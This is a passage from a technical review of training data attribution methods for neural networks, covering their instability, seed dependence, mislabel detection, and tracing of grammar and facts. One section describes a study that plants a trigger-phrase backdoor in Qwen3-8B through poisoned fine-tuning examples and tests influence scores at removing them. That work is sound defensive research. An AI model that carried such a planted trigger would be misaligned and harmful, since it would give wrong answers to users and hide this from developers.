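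A simpler score, the dot product of the gradients at the starting checkpoint, had an LDS of 0.21 and 0.13 on two of these stretches and between −0.08 and 0.10 on four stretches of the smaller model. A score that ignores what happens during training therefore predicts poorly even over 100 steps or fewer. Lee and colleagues also tried to run SOURCE, which approximates unrolling from a few checkpoints, but it exceeded their 24-hour limit. They did not test influence functions with an inverse Hessian, so their results support the exact derivative but provide little evidence about the classical estimate.

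### When training is too unstable

In the full run of the 86-million-parameter model, many of the scores overflowed, and the largest finite one was 5.5 × 10³⁰. Taken literally, this score means that removing one block of 512 tokens would change the loss by more than 10³⁰. A language model's loss is normally a single-digit number.

An influence score can be a correct derivative and still fail to predict the effect of removing an example. The function sin(1000w) has a slope of 1,000 at w = 0 but stays between −1 and 1, so the slope describes the function only very close to 0. If a small change in an example's weight sends training along a different path, the final loss depends on that weight in a similar way, and removing the example is far too large a change for the derivative to predict its effect.

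Limiting the size of the derivative stopped the overflow, but the scores were then no longer the derivative, and their LDS stayed near chance.

This instability is why Ilyas and Engstrom require training to be smooth. Adam-type optimizers break this requirement because they divide by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and the slope of a square root grows without bound near zero. The usual fix is to add a small constant inside the root. In the short stretches of training that Lee and colleagues tested, the scores were not finite without this constant, and the LDS was 0.96 when it was 10⁻⁶. When it was 10⁻⁴, the model no longer learned arithmetic in a full run.

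Another fix is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. Ilyas and Engstrom found that this was enough to make training smooth, but the data used in those early steps then gets no score.

The length of the run also matters. Twelve passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,000 take 600 steps, about a fiftieth of the 30,518 steps in the run that Lee and colleagues could not attribute. On language models, the method has worked only for fine-tuning or short stretches of training, and it is unclear whether any version of it can cover a whole pre-training run.

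Deng and colleagues derived a way to estimate the error in the prediction for each example without retraining, using quantities recorded during the original run. On two small MNIST networks, the estimate had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error in the predicted parameters. The estimated error grows with the square of the predicted change in the parameters, so the examples that appear to matter most tend to have the least reliable predictions.

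### When the seed is unknown

MAGIC requires the initial parameters, the batch order and every optimizer setting. Developers can record these, but outsiders with only the released weights cannot use the method. Many questions are also about future training runs, such as how keeping a document in the next training set would affect the resulting model.

Scores from one run may be almost unrelated to scores from another. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, the correlations between rankings were 0.00 to 0.08. Changing the batch size, optimizer or smoothing constant gave correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. The most influential 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

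Patterns across whole formats did carry over between runs. Worked examples and isolated facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. To test each format's overall effect, Lee and colleagues deleted one format at a time and retrained for eight epochs with three seeds. The models solved no test problems without the worked examples and 126 without the isolated facts, compared with 148 after deleting the same number of random blocks. The worked examples use the same layout as the test, which may explain part of their effect.

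Ilyas and Engstrom point out that predictions for single models can be averaged over many seeds to predict the average model, but predictions for the average model cannot be turned into predictions for a single one. The averaging may take many runs. If the effects in two runs have a correlation of 0.05, the average score over K runs should have the following correlation with the true average effect:

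| Runs averaged | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.92 |

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* also combines predictions from many runs, but uses them to estimate the whole distribution of retrained models, not just its average. For one test example, 100 backward passes would take as much computation as 300 to 500 ordinary training runs, which is at least as much as an LDS evaluation needs.

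Averaging derivatives over runs works only if each run is smooth enough to differentiate. The average loss over many unstable runs may well change smoothly with the data, since the irregularities of separate runs can cancel. But if the derivatives are as large as 10³⁰ and of both signs, their average would need an impossibly large number of runs to converge. For long, unstable training, estimating the average effect probably requires either retraining or a method that does not follow each run step by step.

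### Different questions with exact answers

Li and colleagues argue that researchers often mistake a mismatch between questions for approximation error. They define an influence question by three choices:

- the behaviour to explain, such as the loss on a test example or the margin by which the correct answer wins
- the intervention, such as removing a training example or giving it more weight
- the training process that turns the intervention into a new model, such as a single gradient step or full retraining

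Two methods that differ in any of these can both be exact and still rank the training examples differently. If they match on all three but give different results, at least one is inaccurate. MAGIC's training process is the recorded run, while the classical influence formula describes a return to a nearby minimum. Their LDS therefore differ partly because they estimate different things and partly because of approximation error.

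To isolate the mismatch, Li and colleagues reused the FashionMNIST logistic regression from their test of first-order approximation, with 20,000 training images and a single optimum. For each of 1,000 test images, they ranked 1,000 training images under different definitions of influence. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network trained on 10,000 images.

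| Choice that differs | Rankings compared | τ, FashionMNIST | τ, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.91 | −0.05 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Training process | One gradient step and five | 0.96 | 0.97 |
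| Training process | One gradient step and inverse Hessian | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The soft margin gives the same ranking as the loss because each is a strictly monotonic function of the other. The hard margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. The loss and the logit of the correct class can give different rankings because raising every logit equally changes that logit but not the loss.

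In the last row, a single gradient step and the inverse Hessian produce almost unrelated rankings even in a convex model, where the influence formula is known to predict retraining well. A dot product of gradients can therefore describe one small update accurately but have almost no relation to the effect of retraining. Li and colleagues find the same near-zero agreement in the CIFAR-10 network.

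The results for the intervention depend more on how one distinguishes a different question from an inaccurate answer. When the loss is averaged over 20,000 examples, giving an image an extra weight of 0.1 is equivalent to adding 2,000 copies of it. Removing an image and adding weight to it are two points on the same response function, in opposite directions from the trained model. Li and colleagues compute both points directly, so they attribute the difference to asking two different questions. Someone who used the heavily weighted model to predict the effect of removal would call the same difference an error.

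In the CIFAR-10 network, even the smaller extra weight in the table gave a ranking unrelated to the one for removal, while in logistic regression the two still agreed well. The network has no unique optimum, so the removal and reweighting runs may have reached different solutions for reasons unrelated to the data. The network's results on behaviour and training process closely match those from logistic regression, but its results on the intervention could come from an unstable reference as easily as from a real difference between removal and reweighting.

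## Whether estimates that miss retraining are still useful

An influence score that answers a different question from retraining may still be good enough for a particular job, as Bae and colleagues argue. Whether they are right depends on the use, because a score can meet any of three standards:

- It predicts retraining if the estimated change in the model is close to the change we measure after removing the example.
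- It ranks correctly if examples with larger effects get higher scores, even when the sizes are wrong.
- It finds relevant examples if a person reading the top of the list would agree that they bear on the model's output.

An influence score can match the results of retraining but not a reader's judgment of relevance, or the reverse. For example, leave-one-out retraining gives a duplicated sentence almost no influence, although a reader would call the sentence relevant.

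### Finding mislabelled examples

Suppose the 10 in the example of the mean is a typing error for 1. One way to look for such errors is to estimate how much removing each number would raise the model's loss on that same number. A wrong entry should rank highest, because the rest of the data does not support it.

| Number | Current loss | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
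| 10 | 36 | 18.0 | 28.0 |
| 1 | 9 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Every estimate is about a third too small, but the ranking is correct, with the typing error first. This supports the argument that estimates can find errors without accurately predicting the effect of retraining. However, ranking examples by their current loss gives the same order without gradients or curvature. The two rankings can differ in larger models, where the inverse Hessian raises the score of an example whose features few others share.

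Because influence estimates agree so poorly with retraining, researchers often measure how many corrupted examples a method recovers instead. Bae and colleagues ran such a test on mislabelled digits, but they consider such results too indirect to guide improvements to the estimators.

Li and colleagues tested error detection on a ResNet-18 trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, a known share of which had wrong labels. They ranked these images by how much each seemed to harm the network's behaviour on another 5,000 images with verified labels. They measured this behaviour as the loss, the logit of the correct class or the hard margin.

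They estimated the harm with the classical formula (using LiSSA), with TracIn, and with GradSim, the dot product of two gradients at the end of training. The table gives the results with 20% wrong labels, averaged over three training seeds. The last column is the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, after removing the top 10% of images and retraining.

| Method | Behaviour measured | Mislabelled share of the top 10% | Change in accuracy |
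|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Logit | 83% | +3.2 |
| LiSSA | Margin | 78% | +2.2 |
| TracIn | Margin | 70% | +2.2 |
| LiSSA | Loss | 65% | +1.4 |
| TracIn | Loss | 54% | +1.1 |
| GradSim | Loss | 51% | +0.6 |
| GradSim | Margin | 51% | +0.2 |
| LiSSA | Logit | 49% | +0.1 |
| GradSim | Logit | 39% | −0.4 |
| Similarity of representations | – | 22% | −2.7 |
| Random | – | 20% | −1.7 |

All nine gradient-based scores found more wrong labels than chance. The choice of behaviour mattered about as much as the choice of method. The loss, which is the usual choice, was never the best behaviour for TracIn or LiSSA in the top 10%.

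The accuracy figures are noisier than the detection figures. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points after removing a random 1% of the images, more than after removing a random 10%, which makes no sense as an effect of the data. The top 1% of images ranked by GradSim with the logit was 99.5% mislabelled, yet accuracy fell by 0.8 points on average after removing them. Each seed had only one retraining run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

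The inverse Hessian helped on this network. LiSSA found more wrong labels than GradSim with every measure, except possibly in the smallest selections, where both were nearly perfect with the logit. On VGG-19 and MobileNetV2, the inverse Hessian apparently had almost no effect with the loss, perhaps because LiSSA ran for only 50 steps with damping of 0.05. Li and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.2 here for a random one. LiSSA with the loss scored 0.31 and 0.24 on these two networks, the same as GradSim to two decimals, while TracIn with the logit, which uses no Hessian, scored 0.80 and 0.65.

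These results do not show whether influence is worth computing for this purpose, because Li and colleagues did not include the training loss as a baseline. Another of their experiments suggests that the loss would be a strong baseline. Similarity of representations, which ignores labels, did little better than chance. Multiplying it by a term for the gap between the network's prediction and the given label, which the training loss also measures, raised the mislabelled share of the top 10% from 22% to 43%.

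The loss would probably work best early in training, before the network has memorised the wrong labels. Memorising them also shrinks the gradients of the mislabelled examples, which may help explain why TracIn did well with a checkpoint from every tenth epoch.

### Finding corrupted data in language models

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 science questions. To plant a backdoor, they gave wrong answers to 500 questions that contained a trigger phrase in a certain context. Another 500 contained the phrase in a different context and had correct answers, so a method could not succeed just by looking for the phrase. The fine-tuned model gave the planted answer to 80.9% of new questions with the trigger in the right context.

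They then scored the training examples by their influence on triggered questions, removed the top 500 and retrained. The table also includes TRAK and LESS, two other gradient-based methods.

| Score | Behaviour measured | Share of poisoned examples removed | Backdoor success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Answer logit | 84% | 5.3% |
| TracIn | Loss on the response | 50% | 56.3% |
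| Similarity of representations | – | 49% | 56.8% |
| LESS | Answer margin | 24% | 80.3% |
| GradSim | Answer logit | 22% | 79.5% |
| TRAK | Answer margin | 20% | 79.7% |
| Random | – | 11% | 80.9% |
| Removing all 500 poisoned examples | – | 100% | 5.0% |

Removing the examples that TracIn selected with the answer logit worked as well as removing all the poisoned examples, although it left about 80 of them in the data. This is better evidence than a detection rate alone, because retraining confirmed that the selected examples mattered. The test is still lenient, because the score only has to rank most of a harmful group near the top, in any order.

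The method worked only when the question contained the trigger and asked about the planted answer. In that case, the best score had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.87. When the question lacked the trigger or asked about the correct answer instead, no gradient-based score exceeded 0.31. A developer who does not know that a backdoor exists would not know which question to ask.

In another task, some examples had wrong answers and others had explanations copied from a different question. The answer's logit and margin worked well for finding the wrong answers, with areas under the curve of 0.64 to 0.94, while the explanation loss scored 0.11 to 0.13, barely above chance. The explanation loss was better for finding the mismatched explanations, where GradSim scored 0.60 with it and 0.24 with the answer margin.

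A simpler score that needs no inverse Hessian did very well here too. Li and colleagues multiplied the similarity of the model's internal representations by one term for the training example's error and another for the behaviour they wanted to explain. This score reached 0.98 for wrong answers and 0.51 for mismatched explanations. The choice of layer mattered, because the same score reached only 0.32 and 0.12 at the last layer.

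### Tracing grammar to training sentences

Explaining a language model's ordinary behaviour is harder because nobody planted the cause. Sindlinger and colleagues created a known cause by taking text away. They chose four grammatical patterns and trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each pattern, they proceeded as follows:

1. Find the training sentences that contain the pattern, using a parser or a list of word forms.
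2. Train one model on all the text and another on the text without those sentences.
3. Test both models on pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Keep the pairs where only the model trained on all the text prefers the grammatical sentence.
4. For each remaining pair, take a sample of 5 million training sentences and rank them by how much more they influence the grammatical sentence than the ungrammatical one.
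5. Count how many of the top ten contain the pattern.

They compared GradSim, K-FAC and TrackStar, which estimates curvature from products of the training gradients. All three compress the gradients and scale them to the same length. The baseline was BM25, a search-engine formula that scores texts by the words they share with a query and does not use the model.

For the largest model, the table gives the average share of the top ten that contained the pattern. The paper's main text describes BM25's results on three of the patterns but doesn't give exact figures.

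| Pattern | Pairs | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 69 | 77% | 78% | 86% | Lower than K-FAC |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 191 | 37% | 15% | 50% | Similar to K-FAC |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 33 | 35% | 45% | 51% | Lower than K-FAC |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 354 | 12% | 20% | 30% | 100% |

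K-FAC was the best influence method on every pattern. TrackStar did much worse than GradSim on the "which" questions, although Sindlinger and colleagues call GradSim consistently the weakest.

BM25's perfect score for "himself" is partly a result of the test's design. The two sentences in each pair differ only in that word, and the researchers defined the pattern with a list of word forms, so a word search finds the target sentences easily. K-FAC's score of 30% is still poor for a pattern that a word search can find.

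Many of the other sentences that K-FAC ranked highly were related to the pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". Such a sentence may have affected the model, so a miss in this test is not always an error.

The ranking in step 4 also uses a matching ungrammatical sentence, which someone investigating an output usually doesn't have. When the researchers ranked the training sentences by their influence on the grammatical sentence alone, the results were similar for the "there" and "which" patterns but much worse for the other two.

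### Tracing facts

The same procedure worked less well for facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Sindlinger and colleagues used the 5.6-billion-token model and another trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each fact, they removed sentences that named both entities, and often also sentences that named only one. On average, at most 35% of the top ten sentences named both entities for the first model and 26% for the Wikipedia model. TrackStar, the best influence method, did better than BM25, and K-FAC came close to TrackStar.

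In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences named only one of the two entities. Some of these were among the sentences the researchers had removed, so a sentence could be part of the defined cause without counting as a hit. Short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked highly. The researchers attribute this to scaling gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

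It is also uncertain which facts depended on the sentences removed from training. In the Wikipedia experiment, 261 facts were answered correctly only by the model trained on all the text, and 158 only by the model trained without the supporting sentences. The researchers attribute the second group to interference, since removing "Warsaw" eliminates a wrong answer to questions about other capitals. But each model was trained only once, with a different data order, so chance probably accounts for some of the changes in both directions. Some of the 261 facts may therefore not have depended on the removed sentences, in which case no method could trace them to those sentences.

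Influence estimates also did poorly in earlier tests on facts, according to the review by Sindlinger and colleagues. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a language model on facts it did not know and found that BM25 traced them better than TracIn. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that their own method, TrackStar, was worse than BM25 at retrieving text that states a fact. Ruis and colleagues (2025) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Li and colleagues also cite their own 2025 paper, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, as evidence of instability.

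These results are evidence against using influence functions as search tools. They are weaker evidence about whether influence functions identify causes, because the model may not have learned a fact from the text that states it.

### Why relevance is not enough

A relevant sentence can be a convincing but wrong explanation. The grammar experiments contain three signs that finding relevant sentences is different from ranking causes.

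The models had not learned every test pair from the removed sentences. Scores that track causes should lead to the target sentences much more often for the pairs that the model did learn from them. Sindlinger and colleagues found a rather small difference for the "which" questions and "himself", so the scores for these patterns may reflect resemblance between sentences more than what the model learned from them.

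The retrieved sentences also tended to share exact words with the test sentence. Among the sentences K-FAC retrieved for "himself" and similar words in the largest model, 96% contained the same word as the test sentence, and only 3.5% contained a different word of the same kind, such as "themselves".

Finally, methods that disagreed about individual sentences could have similar success rates. In a small test with 16 pairs per pattern, the researchers compared K-FAC on compressed gradients with an uncompressed version that processes the test sentences in batches. The Spearman correlations between different versions' scores for the target sentences were as low as 0.20, but the batched version's share of hits was never more than 6 percentage points behind the best, so the share of hits doesn't show which version ranks the sentences correctly.

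For the same reason, a better approximation to the curvature may not visibly improve the results. Correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues raised the average share of hits only from 55.9% to 56.1%. The eigenvalues mattered much more in Hong and colleagues' experiments on perceptrons, which tested the estimates against retraining.

### What to check before relying on a score

The required standard depends on what someone will do with the score.

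| Use | What the score has to get right | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a model trained without certain data | The size of the effect | Retrain without several groups of examples and compare the changes with the predictions |
| Finding bad data to inspect or remove | Most of the bad examples near the top | Plant known errors and compare the score with the training loss |
| Choosing data for a short fine-tuning run | The order of the effects on that run | Fine-tune on the top examples and on random ones |
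| Explaining why a model produced an output | True causes at the top | Retrain without the top examples and without similar ones that scored low |
| Finding related text to read | Relevance | Compare the results with BM25 |

Influence estimates have worked best for finding bad data, though simpler gradient scores often do as well or better. They can also help choose data for brief fine-tuning, as the corrections to BERT's mistakes showed. For finding related text, BM25 is the best first choice because it takes little compute and was hard to beat at finding text about facts in the earlier studies.

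A developer who reads a list of influential sentences to explain an output usually wants to know what caused it, so a plausible list isn't enough. A useful control is to remove low-scoring examples that resemble the top-scoring ones, because removing any large group of training examples on the same topic may change the output, regardless of their scores.

Dividing payment or blame among the owners of training data requires influence estimates that are accurate in size as well as correctly ranked. The evidence does not support using influence estimates on language models for this. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that wrong scores could lead to unfair compensation, unwarranted blame and the removal of the wrong data.

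Before any of these uses, practitioners should recompute the scores with a different damping constant and, if possible, a model trained with another seed. If the top examples change completely, the list does not describe a stable property of the data. They should also try several measures of the behaviour. For a wrong answer, the margin between it and its closest competitor may be more informative than the average loss over a long response, because the answer's few tokens have little effect on that average.

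Retraining without the top-ranked examples is the strongest check, and it is feasible for small models. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating all their reported experiments, including the training, would take about 730 hours on a single GPU. A smaller model can stand in for one that is too large to retrain, but the result may not carry over. In their experiments, the share of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences that contained the "himself" pattern fell considerably as the models grew.
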